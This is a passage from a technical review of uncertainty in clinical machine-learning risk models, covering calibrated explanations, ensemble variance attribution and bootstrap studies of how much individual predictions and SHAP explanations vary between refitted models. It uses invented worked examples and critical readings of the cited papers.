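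2. Change one feature. If it is a category, try every other category. If it is a number, find a nearby threshold and try three typical values from the calibration patients on the other side of it (the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles).
3. Recalibrate the prediction for each altered record.
4. Subtract the average merged probability of the altered records from that of the actual record. The difference is the feature's weight. Subtracting the average p₁ and the average p₀ instead gives the two ends of the weight's interval.

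In one of their examples, a patient has a diabetes risk of about 60%, and a glucose level above 106.5 has a weight of 11 points. The invented values below show how such a weight could arise.

| | p₀ | p₁ | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 57% | 64% | 59.8% |
| Glucose changed to 85 | 42% | 48% | 45.3% |
| Glucose changed to 94 | 46% | 52% | 49.1% |
| Glucose changed to 101 | 50% | 57% | 53.3% |
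| Average of the altered records | 46.0% | 52.3% | 49.2% |

The weight is 59.8 − 49.2 = 10.6 points. Its interval runs from 59.8 − 52.3 = 7.5 points to 59.8 − 46.0 = 13.8 points.

This interval treats the 59.8% as exact. If the actual record's probability could also be anywhere from 57% to 64%, the difference would range from 4.7 to 18 points. The Venn–Abers guarantee also doesn't cover the altered records, because they don't come from the same population as the calibration set. Venn–Abers gives an altered record the observed frequency among real patients with the same score, who may be quite different from the patient the altered record describes.

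Unlike Shapley values, the weights also don't add up to the prediction. The method changes one feature at a time, so it would make both warning signs in the earlier example look unimportant.

### Tests on 25 datasets

Löfström and colleagues tested the method with random forests and XGBoost on 25 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, including several on diabetes, heart disease and liver disease. They explained the same 20 test cases 30 times and measured how much the weight of the most influential feature varied. With the model and calibration set fixed, the variance was practically zero, as expected for a method that involves almost no random sampling.

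In a second experiment, they drew new training and calibration sets each time and refitted the model. The average variance was 0.015 for XGBoost and 0.012 for random forests, or standard deviations of about 12 and 11 percentage points. On the diabetes data, the standard deviations were 13 and 12 points, both larger than the 11-point weight for glucose in the example. With a different sample of patients, the weight for glucose could easily have been near zero or above 20 points.

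Löfström and colleagues nevertheless call the method fairly robust, because the weights varied about as much as the model's own probabilities. An explanation can't be steadier than the model it explains, so this is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether glucose matters. The comparison also needs some caution, because the reported variance of the model's probabilities is nearly the same for most of the 25 datasets, although they differ greatly in size and subject.

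The method computes the interval around a weight from a single fitted model, so the interval does not include this variation. The experiments did not test how often the intervals contain the weight a refit would give, or the true difference in risk.

### A faster version

The original method took an average of 0.220 seconds per explanation on the 25 datasets, and Fast Calibrated Explanations took 0.002 seconds. The faster version does most of its computation in advance. It shuffles one feature at a time, or adds noise to it, across the whole calibration set and fits a separate recalibration map to each altered set. To explain a prediction, it only looks up the patient's score in each map. Unlike the original's, its explanations don't include a condition such as "glucose above 106.5".

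The random noise also makes the explanations less stable. On the 31 datasets with numerical outcomes, Löfström and colleagues found that the top feature's weight typically had a standard deviation of 0.002 between reruns, compared with 0.003 for LIME and 0 for the original method. When they refitted the model, the faster version varied less than LIME, SHAP or the original method. But for numerical predictions, its weights have the same relative sizes for every case, so it gives little information about any particular case. Löfström and colleagues accept that it is much less useful for these predictions.

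They also explained the probability that an outcome would exceed a fixed threshold. Here even the original method was unstable, with a typical standard deviation of about 6 percentage points between reruns of the same model. A small shift in the predicted value can greatly change the probability of exceeding a nearby threshold.

### Changes that would make a prediction more certain

Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024), in *Ensured*, use the same method to look for changes to a record that would narrow the interval around its probability. They call these "ensured" explanations. Because there are often many, they rank them by a score. For changes that keep or raise confidence in the predicted class, the score is

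(1 − w)(1 − U) + wP,

where P is the new probability of that class, U is the width of its interval, and w is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the importance of P. With w = 0.5, a change that leads to a 90% probability and an interval 10 points wide scores 0.90. A change that leads to 95% and an interval 25 points wide scores 0.85.

In a wine quality dataset, each case had an average of 13 single-feature changes with 100 calibration cases, and about 36% of these changes narrowed the interval. With 500 calibration cases, the average rose to 15 changes, and 42% narrowed the interval. For one wine, the most useful change was lowering the chlorides from 0.06 to below 0.04.

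Löfström and colleagues suggest that a doctor could use such explanations to find out how to reduce uncertainty about a cancer diagnosis. But the explanations only show that the model would be more certain about a different patient, such as one whose glucose is 90 when the actual patient's is 150. Reducing uncertainty about the actual patient would take more data on similar patients or a new measurement.

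An ensured explanation also gives less information about the features than it seems to. Venn–Abers gives the same interval to every record with the same score, so a change to the features can narrow the interval only by moving the score to where the calibration set allows a more precise estimate of the frequency. Two changes that lead to the same score narrow the interval equally, even if one describes a common kind of patient and the other describes a patient who could not exist.

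### Explaining why models disagree

A more direct approach is to ask which features cause the uncertainty. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, do this for ensembles, where the uncertainty is the variance of the members' predictions. They explain each member's prediction separately, then calculate the variance and covariance of the explanations.

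The five networks predicted 5%, 6%, 8%, 11% and 20% for Patient C. Suppose all five have a baseline of 4% and use only age and smoking.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (points) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Smoking (points) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 27.2 |
| Total (points) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 6 | 29.2 |

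The covariance of the two attributions is 0.8. It counts twice, once for each order of the pair, so the parts add up to the variance of the predictions: 0.4 + 27.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 29.2. Age contributes more to the average prediction, but almost all the disagreement among the networks is about smoking. A doctor could check the smoking history, and a developer could collect more data on smokers.

Covariances can also be negative. Suppose half the networks attribute 6 points to body mass index and none to waist circumference, and the other half do the reverse. Every network predicts 10%, so the variance of the predictions is 0, even though each attribution has a variance of 9. The covariance of −9 counts twice in the sum and cancels both variances.

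Bley and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets with numerical outcomes, using ensembles of ten networks. They ranked the features by their contribution to the variance, replaced them one after another with other plausible values, and scored how quickly the variance fell, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. The best version of their method averaged 0.269, compared with 0.288 for the same explanation technique without the covariance step and 0.303 for sampled Shapley values, although Shapley values scored better on one of the seven datasets. The method also scored better on average with Monte Carlo dropout.

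The best version used each feature's own variance and ignored the covariances. In the body mass index example, it would give a total of 18 for a prediction on which all the networks agree. Bley and colleagues suggest that covariances become less reliable as the test changes more features. Their test also measures only which features drive the ensemble's disagreement, and an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer.

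Their experiment with photographs of faces is more convincing, because the cause of the uncertainty was known. They trained five networks to classify faces as male or female, using only photographs without eyeglasses. The networks' disagreement about people with glasses came largely from the glasses, and further training on the photographs that had been left out reduced the glasses' contribution. However, they measured this on the 100 photographs whose uncertainty had fallen the most, which favours a clear result.

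Other methods use Shapley values to divide uncertainty, replacing the prediction in the formula with a measure of uncertainty. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the choice of measure determines what the explanation describes. Entropy, the variance of predictions and the width of a prediction interval can each give a different explanation.

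*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) lists properties that such explanations should have. One is that a feature the model doesn't use should get a zero share of the uncertainty. Bley and colleagues' method also satisfies this if the underlying explanations do. A more debatable property is that if a feature contributes more to the prediction in one model than in another, its share of the uncertainty must not be lower in the first model. But a model may rely more on smoking because it was trained on data from more smokers, and then its uncertainty about smoking should be lower.

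### When to withhold an explanation

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the type of explanation by the type of uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system reports that the model lacks relevant training data instead of giving an ordinary explanation. If aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows a counterfactual, the most similar training case with a different outcome. If both are low, it shows SHAP values.

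They tested the last two rules on ten small tabular datasets. With a measure of aleatoric uncertainty based on the nearest training cases, the rank correlation between uncertainty and distance to the counterfactual ranged from −0.89 to −0.45. A negative correlation is nearly automatic here, because the measure is high when nearby cases have mixed outcomes, which means that a case with a different outcome is close by. With a random forest's entropy as the measure, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to 0.30.

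The evidence for SHAP is weaker. Zhu and colleagues measured how much SHAP values changed after small changes to the input. Across the datasets and three measures of aleatoric uncertainty, the correlation between uncertainty and this instability ranged from −0.31 to 0.68. It was mostly positive, as they expected. Leaving out the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty often strengthened the correlation, but for the random forest's entropy on breast cancer data it fell from 0.36 to 0.07.

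Zhu and colleagues support their rule for withholding explanations mainly with examples. In one, SHAP explained the prediction for a glass sample by two features on which the sample was unlike anything in the training data. This example shows why someone might reject that explanation, but not whether rejected explanations are generally worse.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They added noise to the inputs and used Kendall's τ to compare the feature rankings before and after. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for SHAP explanations of a random forest, where epistemic uncertainty is the variance among the trees. An explanation counts as stable if τ is at least 0.7.

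| Dataset | Average τ, all explanations | Average τ, least uncertain half | Stable explanations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.740 | 0.777 | 43% |
| Dry beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 39% |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 43% |

Withholding the uncertain half of the explanations made the rest more stable, but it also discarded about two in five of the stable ones. With LIME and a neural network on the wine data, the average τ instead fell from 0.747 to 0.725.

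Part of the improvement in the table probably comes from removing the noisiest records, because the test mixed ten levels of noise and measured uncertainty after adding it. In a separate test, Mikriukov and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting cases by their uncertainty before adding any noise, then applying the same noise to all of them. On all three datasets, SHAP explanations were clearly least stable for the most uncertain third of cases.

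Their main result, a set of strong negative correlations between uncertainty and stability, is less informative because they calculated the correlations from averages at a few noise levels. More noise raises average uncertainty and lowers average stability, so the correlation can be close to −1 even if uncertainty doesn't predict which cases have unstable explanations.

Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that explanations are more faithful to the model when its prediction is certain, because removing the top features changed the log-odds of those predictions more. A prediction near 0% or 100% has further to move in log-odds than one near 50%, so the changes could be larger even if the explanations were equally faithful.

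### Are explanations unstable where forecasts are uncertain?

In *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models*, Breeden (2025) responds to the criticism that LIME and SHAP explanations change abruptly near decision boundaries. Breeden argues that the forecasts there are also uncertain, so nobody should use them, and recommends that lenders first check whether a forecast is usable. If it is, the explanation will be stable. If it isn't, the lender should fall back on a simpler model such as logistic regression.

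The evidence comes from four artificial mathematical functions, not real data. Breeden calculated two measures of forecast uncertainty and several measures of instability at random points. The table gives the range of correlations across the four functions.

| | Spread of predictions after small input changes | Error of LIME's linear fit (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness of the function | 0.996 to 1.000 | −0.21 to 0.15 |
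| Variation in slopes nearby | −0.19 to 0.15 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Agreement on the top features | 0.07 to 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.07 |

The near-perfect correlations arise because the paired measures are almost the same quantity. If the inputs vary randomly with a small standard deviation σ, the predictions vary by about σ times the steepness of the function. Breeden derives this formula and presents it as theoretical support for the claim. Similarly, if a straight line fits the function badly, the fitted slopes vary from place to place. The other correlations are weak, so a point with high uncertainty on one measure may not have high instability on the other. Agreement on the top features, which is probably closest to what a loan applicant or a patient would notice, has little relation to either measure of uncertainty.

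Steepness is also a poor measure of instability. Suppose a model predicts 5% plus 1 point for each unit of a blood marker, so every patient gets the same explanation of 1 point per unit. If the slope were 3 points per unit, Breeden's measures of uncertainty and instability would both triple, but the explanation would still be the same for everyone.

These measures also do not capture whether the data support a forecast. The functions are fully known, and neither measure uses outcomes or training data. Patient A's 10% forecast is based on little evidence, yet a logistic regression could give A a stable explanation, because small changes to A's record would barely change the model's output.

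A weaker version of the claim holds for refitted models, because a refit that changes a prediction must also change the Shapley values or the baseline. *RoSHAP* (2026) cites earlier work in which uncertainty in predictions led to unstable attributions, especially for cases unlike the training data. But explanations can also change when predictions stay the same, as they did for the networks whose explanations differed on body mass index and waist circumference.

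Confident predictions can have unstable explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran SHAP several times on the same trained models and compared predictions of at least 90% or at most 10% with those between 40% and 60%. The confident predictions generally had more stable explanations, but some of their feature rankings differed between runs at least as much as random rankings would. On one dataset, several types of model had less stable rankings for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. This is probably because the attributions are small and close together where predictions hardly change, so a little sampling noise can reorder them. The predicted probability is often the only sign of certainty that a user sees, but a probability near 0% or 100% is not the same as low epistemic uncertainty.

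A stable explanation can also accompany a wrong prediction. For example, a model may correctly predict a 10% risk for patients at one hospital but make the same prediction at a second hospital, where similar patients have a 20% risk. If the records and background data are the same at both hospitals, the Shapley values are too. Rerunning SHAP or slightly changing a record also has the same effect at both, so the explanations are equally stable.

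## Resampling studies of clinical models

The developers of a clinical model usually have one dataset, so they get one model and one predicted risk for each patient. A different sample from the same population would have produced a different model. Resampling studies estimate how much a patient's predicted risk depends on which sample the developers had.

### Refitting the model on bootstrap samples

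Riley and Collins recommend the following procedure for a dataset of *n* patients:

1. Develop the model on all *n* patients and record its prediction for each of them.
2. Draw *n* patients at random from the same data, with replacement. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. Repeat the whole model-building process on this bootstrap sample.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
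5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

Step 3 has to include every choice the developers based on the data, such as selecting predictors, tuning settings and recalibrating. If they picked 7 of 27 predictors and every refit starts from those 7, the refits will agree more than they should.

A prediction instability plot puts each patient's original prediction on the horizontal axis and the refits' predictions for that patient on the vertical axis, so a stable model gives a narrow band around the diagonal. Riley and Collins call the middle 95% of a patient's predictions a stability interval. They avoid "confidence interval" because that term would suggest that the interval probably contains the patient's true risk.

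Two measures summarise how much the predictions for one patient vary across refitted models. Suppose the original model predicts 12%, doctors treat at 10% or more, and ten refits predict 6%, 8%, 9%, 11%, 11%, 12%, 13%, 15%, 18% and 22%. The mean absolute prediction error, or MAPE, is the average distance between the refits' predictions and the original prediction, here 3.5 percentage points. The classification instability index is the share of refits that put the patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model. Three of the ten refits predict less than 10%, so the index is 30%.

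The index also depends on how close the patient is to the threshold. Patients A and B from the earlier example both have a predicted risk of 10%, based on 20 and 2,000 similar patients. If the model simply reports the observed frequency among those patients, the measures are:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 5.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Classification instability index at 10% | 39% | 49% |

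B's prediction is ten times as stable, but a refit is more likely to change B's classification because even a tiny fall takes the prediction below 10%. The change matters little for B, since treating and not treating have almost the same expected harm so near the threshold.

### From the average risk to the individual

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability: in the average predicted risk, the distribution of predicted risks, subgroups and individuals. They illustrated these with a simulated population in which half the people have the outcome. One predictor affects the risk and ten others are noise. For each sample size, they developed 1,000 models, each on a fresh sample, and applied them all to the same 100,000 people. The models used the LASSO, a version of logistic regression that shrinks the weights and sets some to zero.

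With 100 people per sample, 95% of the models had an average predicted risk between 42% and 58%. With 5,000 people, the range was 49% to 51%. Individual predictions were much less stable. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, predictions ranged from 14% to 85% when the samples had 100 people. Even with 5,000, predictions for someone with this risk could be off by about 10 percentage points.

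A published formula gives a minimum sample of 385 people for this population, which is enough to estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points. At that sample size, the calibration curves were fairly stable, but the predictions for individuals still varied widely.

### How instability turns into miscalibration

When Riley and Collins applied the models to the whole population, those developed from smaller samples had calibration curves that strayed further from the diagonal. Instability therefore appears as miscalibration in new data.

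The highest predictions are too high partly because of chance errors. Suppose the true log-odds vary between people with a variance of 4, and the noise predictors add independent errors with a variance of 1. Many people with a predicted risk of 90% then have positive errors, and only about 82% of all people with that prediction have the outcome.

Recalibration could lower the 90% prediction to 82%, but it can't distinguish between the people who share that prediction. In this example, about a third of them have true risks below 70% or above 93%.

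### Sample size and method in heart attack patients

Riley and Collins then applied the bootstrap to GUSTO-I, a trial dataset of 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. They used the full dataset and random subsets, with seven real predictors and sometimes 20 added noise predictors.

| Model | Patients | Deaths | Average MAPE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 40,830 | 2,851 | 0.27 |
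| Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 300 | 21 | 3.0 |
| Logistic regression, 27 predictors | 752 | 53 | 3.8 |
| LASSO, 27 predictors | 752 | 53 | 2.9 |
| LASSO, 7 predictors | 752 | 53 | 1.9 |
| Random forest, default settings | 752 | 53 | 4.7 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 752 | 53 | 1.9 |
| Random forest, shallow trees, Platt scaling | 752 | 53 | 4.5 |

An average MAPE of 3 percentage points is large when the average risk is 7%. Although 752 patients is the recommended minimum for seven predictors, a patient with an original prediction of 40% had a stability interval of about 20% to 60% under the LASSO. The LASSO reduced the instability caused by the noise predictors but didn't remove it, because different refits kept different noise predictors.

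The last row shows a drawback of recalibration that the benchmarks in the earlier section didn't measure. Riley and Collins set aside 300 of the 752 patients for Platt scaling, and the average MAPE more than doubled. They attribute this mainly to the smaller training set. The calibration set was also small, with only about 21 deaths at the average rate, so the recalibration map changed from refit to refit.

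In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) used 500 refits of a LASSO model with eight predictors to compare the full GUSTO-I data with a subset of 500 patients.

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average MAPE | 0.28 points | 2.3 points |
| Largest MAPE | 2.7 points | 14 points |
| Range of refits for a patient at 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |

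The AUC does not measure how much a patient's prediction varies between refits. It was slightly higher for the model fitted to the small dataset, and 95% of that model's refits had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.82. At a treatment threshold of 10%, some patients with an original prediction of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in a refit.

An unstable model can still be useful, according to the article. Prescribing statins to everyone above a risk threshold may reduce heart disease in the population even if the model picks some of the wrong people. Instability also matters less for patients at very high risk, because every plausible prediction would lead to the same treatment.

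### Which risk to report

In their 2025 article, Riley and colleagues argue that developers should always quantify the uncertainty of individual risks, even if doctors don't pass it on to every patient. For a model developed on 500 GUSTO-I patients, 10,000 refits gave an interval from 8% to 58% around one patient's predicted risk of 24%. They add that the modelling process must first produce calibrated predictions, since an interval around a miscalibrated risk helps little.

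They also suggest replacing the original prediction with the average over the refits. In their example, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The original model puts his risk at 5.1%, which favours a biopsy, but the refits average 4.7%, which is below his threshold.

For a decision between two options, the average of a second-order distribution is the right figure, but the refits may not represent that distribution well. Their median is 4.3%, so they are systematically lower than the original model as well as more spread out. The standard bootstrap correction for bias, which assumes that the original model differs from the truth as the refits differ from the original, would raise the man's estimated risk to 5.5%. The example shows that the choice of method can change a decision, but not that 4.7% is the better estimate.

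### Modelling choices that the AUC doesn't reveal

Bootstrap refits all repeat the same modelling procedure. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) varied the procedure instead. They used the records of 3.9 million patients in England to develop a series of models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. Model A had the predictors of QRISK2, the model that English guidelines then recommended, and each later model added something. The table covers the women to whom model A gave a risk of 9% to 10%.

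| Model | Change from the previous model | Middle 95% of these women's risks |
|---|---|---|
| B | Predictors from QRISK3 | 8.0% to 13.5% |
| C | Five more, including anxiety and alcohol abuse | 7.7% to 16.1% |
| D | Calendar year | 4.9% to 15.0% |
| E | Region | 4.6% to 15.5% |
| F | Plausible values for missing measurements, instead of averages | 4.4% to 16.3% |

Model A's own 95% confidence interval for these women ran from 9.1% to 9.9% on average. With millions of patients, a bootstrap of model A would therefore have made their risks look almost exact. Harrell's C, a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time, hardly changed across the models, at 0.86 or 0.87 for women and 0.84 or 0.85 for men.

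Some of this variation is not error, because a model with more predictors should give different risks to women who have the same values on model A's predictors, as in the earlier example with the blood marker.

Calendar year had the largest effect. Cardiovascular disease became about 4% less common each year, which adds up to a fall of about a third over a decade. A model that pools patients from 1998 to 2015 and ignores the trend will overestimate risk for recent patients. Pate and colleagues estimate that 6.7 million people in England had a risk of at least 10% under model A in 2016, the threshold for offering statins. Under model F, 3.8 million of them would fall below it. (The article's abstract describes these people as becoming eligible for statins, but its results show that they would lose eligibility.)

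Harrell's C does not detect this because the trend lowers risk by about the same factor for everyone who enters in a given year, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A calibration check on recent patients could have detected it.

The 3.8 million figure also depends on whether the trend continued after 2015 and on what caused it. If statins produced part of the fall, withdrawing them from people with lower predicted risks could reverse it. Pate and colleagues found an even steeper fall, about 6% a year, among people already taking statins, which suggests that other causes contributed.

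### The same data with a different random seed

Neural networks trained on identical data can give different predictions if their random seeds differ, as in a deep ensemble. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) compares this variation with the effect of drawing new training data.

They propose two measures. The empirical prediction interval width is the width of the middle 95% of a patient's predictions across refits. The empirical decision flip rate is the share of pairs of refits that put the patient on different sides of the threshold. In the earlier example with ten refits, three predicted less than 10% and seven predicted more, so 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 47%. Unlike the classification instability index, the flip rate doesn't treat the original model as a reference.

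Miller and Blume trained each model 100 times on simulated data. The table gives the average interval width, in percentage points, for patients with true risks between 40% and 50%.

| | New data, 500 patients | New data, 5,000 patients | New seed only, 500 patients | New seed only, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard fitting | 26.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random fitting | 24.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
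| Small neural network | 38.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| Larger neural network | 49.1 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 9.3 |

The models had nearly the same average log-loss, between 0.517 and 0.536, but the larger network's intervals were almost twice as wide as those of standard logistic regression.

With 500 patients, changing only the seed gave the larger network intervals 28% as wide as new data did, so Miller and Blume overstate the seed's effect at this sample size when they describe it as comparable to that of new data. With 5,000 patients the figure was 60%, so the seed matters more, relative to new data, when data are plentiful. The second row also shows that the seed affects less flexible models such as logistic regression. Logistic regression has a single best solution, but a fitting method that takes random steps towards it can stop in a slightly different place each time. Standard fitting would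 have removed this variation, which accounted for most of the model's instability with 5,000 patients.

On GUSTO-I, neural networks were again less stable than logistic regression. Much of the variation was among patients whose predicted risk was far above the 7% decision threshold, so it often didn't change the decision.

Predictions from images can vary much more. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images for which the 50 networks didn't all give the same prediction ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. This is a strict measure, since an image counts even if only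 one network differs from the rest.

The networks are "equally valid" in that a statistical test found almost no pairs that differed in accuracy. But even between networks for which the test found no difference, accuracy on breast ultrasound varied by up to 16%, so some may really have been better than others. More accurate networks tended to agree more. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a larger network for breast ultrasound, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points.

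### Training a model to agree with its refits

Averaging the refits, as an ensemble does, is the simplest way to reduce instability. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, propose a way to get a similar effect from a single neural network. They first train 200 networks on bootstrap samples. They then train the final network on the original data, minimising

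log-loss + λ × average of |log f_b(x) − log f(x)|,

where f(x) is the final network's prediction for a patient, f_b(x) is the prediction of a bootstrap network, and the average is over patients and bootstrap networks. The larger λ is, the more closely the final network has to follow the bootstrap networks.

They tested the method on GUSTO-I, on 4,434 people from the Framingham heart disease study, and on 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients from the SUPPORT study.

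| | GUSTO-I | Framingham | SUPPORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the bootstrap median, ordinary network | 5.9 points | 8.8 points | 9.2 points |
| Same, with the penalty | 1.9 points | 5.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Predictions significantly far from the median, ordinary network | 87% | 55% | 58% |
| Same, with the penalty | 14% | 21% | 40% |

These results are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. For each patient, the penalty is smallest when the prediction equals the median of the bootstrap predictions, and the table measures the distance from that same median. A direct test would repeat the whole procedure on new samples and compare the final networks.

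The 87% is also suspicious. If the ordinary network were typical of the bootstrap networks, about 5% of its predictions would differ significantly from the median. Its training probably differed systematically from theirs, and the penalty may have corrected that difference more than it reduced sampling variation.

### The price of smaller variation

A model that predicts the overall frequency for everyone is very stable, so low variation can't be the only goal. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30%, and the refits' predictions for that patient average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The developers then move every prediction part of the way towards the population average of 10%.

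| Distance moved | Average prediction | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10 points | 0.0100 |
| One fifth | 26% | 8 points | 0.0080 |
| One half | 20% | 5 points | 0.0125 |
| All the way | 10% | 0 points | 0.0400 |

A little shrinkage reduces the total error because it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias. Shrinking the predictions halfway makes them twice as stable but less accurate for this patient. An instability plot would show only the gain in stability. The AUC wouldn't reveal the loss of accuracy either, because the patients stay in the same order.

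Matijevic and Yau found no substantial change in AUC, but they did not report calibration. Their penalty pulls predictions towards those of the bootstrap networks rather than the population average, so any added bias would come from errors those networks share.

Miller and Blume acknowledge the same trade-off between simple and flexible models. Their simulation can't show how large it is in practice because they generated the outcomes from a logistic regression, which gives logistic regression an advantage. If the true pattern has thresholds or interactions, a neural network's lower bias might justify its wider intervals.

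### Explanations across refits

Riley and Collins consider it pointless to explain an unstable model, because its LIME and SHAP explanations will be unstable too. The evidence is more mixed, since explanations can vary either more or less than predictions.

Matijevic and Yau calculated SHAP values for the members of their bootstrap ensembles. On the Framingham data, which had only six predictors, systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the top two in importance in one network and near the bottom in some others. The two measurements are closely related, so a network can rely on either one or spread the weight between them and other predictors.

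Matijevic and Yau see having one explanation as a reason to prefer a single network to an ensemble. But the Shapley values of an averaged prediction are the averages of the members' Shapley values, so an ensemble also has one explanation. Training a single network on another sample might change the ranking of the features, but one network can't show that variation. Matijevic and Yau compared the SHAP values of the penalised network with those of the ordinary one and found rank correlations of 0.86 on GUSTO-I, 0.92 on Framingham and 0.53 on SUPPORT. These correlations indicate how much the penalty changes an explanation, but not how much a new sample would.

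The problem is worse with thousands of correlated predictors. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, rebuilt a published workflow that reports the 50 most important genes for a classification and refitted it on 20 resamples of its patients. No gene on the averaged list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits, and the closest refit had only 23 of the list's 50 genes. The disagreement remained when every refit was used to explain the same patients.

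In a separate experiment, Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions with varying degrees of shrinkage to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strong and weak shrinkage. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of 100 data splits with strong shrinkage and in none with weak shrinkage. Averaging the explanations didn't resolve this disagreement, because the resulting list depended on the range of shrinkage settings the researcher chose. These models classify tissue samples rather than predict patients' risks, and clinical risk models with a handful of predictors leave less room for one predictor to replace another.

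*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. In its check for instability, developers train 25 models with different seeds, calculate each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and test every pair of features. A pair counts as unstable if the average difference between the two features' values is less than 1.96 standard errors.

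This check can miss much of the instability. Suppose the mean difference between two features across models is half the standard deviation of that difference. With 25 models, the mean is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so the pair passes, although about 31% of single models would rank the two features in the opposite order. The check shows whether the average ranking is reliable, which is useful only to someone who reports the average.

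*RoSHAP* also refits the model on resampled data, but scores each feature on how often, how strongly and how consistently it contributes. Models that used only the top-scoring features performed about as well as models that used every feature. The score suits a developer who wants a short list of predictors. It may undervalue a feature that contains much of the same information as another, because each refit may use only one of the two.

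Explanations can also vary less between models than the predicted risks do. In the thrombosis study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, the five models predicted very different risks for some patients but had the same two most important predictors, the D-dimer blood test and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely. The models differed in how much these predictors changed the risk, which matters more to a doctor who has to compare the risk with a threshold.

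*Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* reports very stable explanations. Across 100 bootstrap samples of 165 children, each of the same five features ranked in the top five 98 to 100 times. However, the paper describes calculating SHAP values for the best model on each sample and doesn't mention refitting it. If the model stayed the same, the result shows only that its explanations don't depend on which children it is applied to. A model trained on a different set of 165 children might still have relied on different features.

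### Errors that every refit shares

All these methods measure disagreement, so they miss errors on which the models agree. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 networks misclassified. A hospital that referred only images on which the networks disagreed to a doctor would not refer these. Pate and colleagues' model A is another example, since every bootstrap refit would have left out the falling rate of cardiovascular disease.

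Testing a model on new patients can reveal such errors. Riley and colleagues (2025) show a calibration curve from an external validation of a model that predicts breast cancer recurrence within five years. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the actual risk ran from about 25% to 45%. Refitting the model on its original data could have produced a narrow interval around 20%.

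Bootstrap samples also contain only patients from the hospitals in the original data. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that researchers tested on 10,014 patients from 12 studies. On average, the predicted number of cases was 1.02 times the observed number, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.32. With 1,897 cases, chance in the outcomes alone would have given an interval of only about 4% on either side. Most of the remaining width must come from differences between the studies, which varied in their mix of patients and in how common thrombosis was. If the studies counted about equally, the ratio would be below 0.65 or above 1.6 in roughly a third of them.

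A developer with data from several hospitals can include some of the variation between them by resampling whole hospitals instead of individual patients. With data from one hospital, every refit reflects that hospital's case mix, test equipment and recording habits, and a larger sample from the same hospital only makes the refits more similar.

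## Observation of clinical models in use

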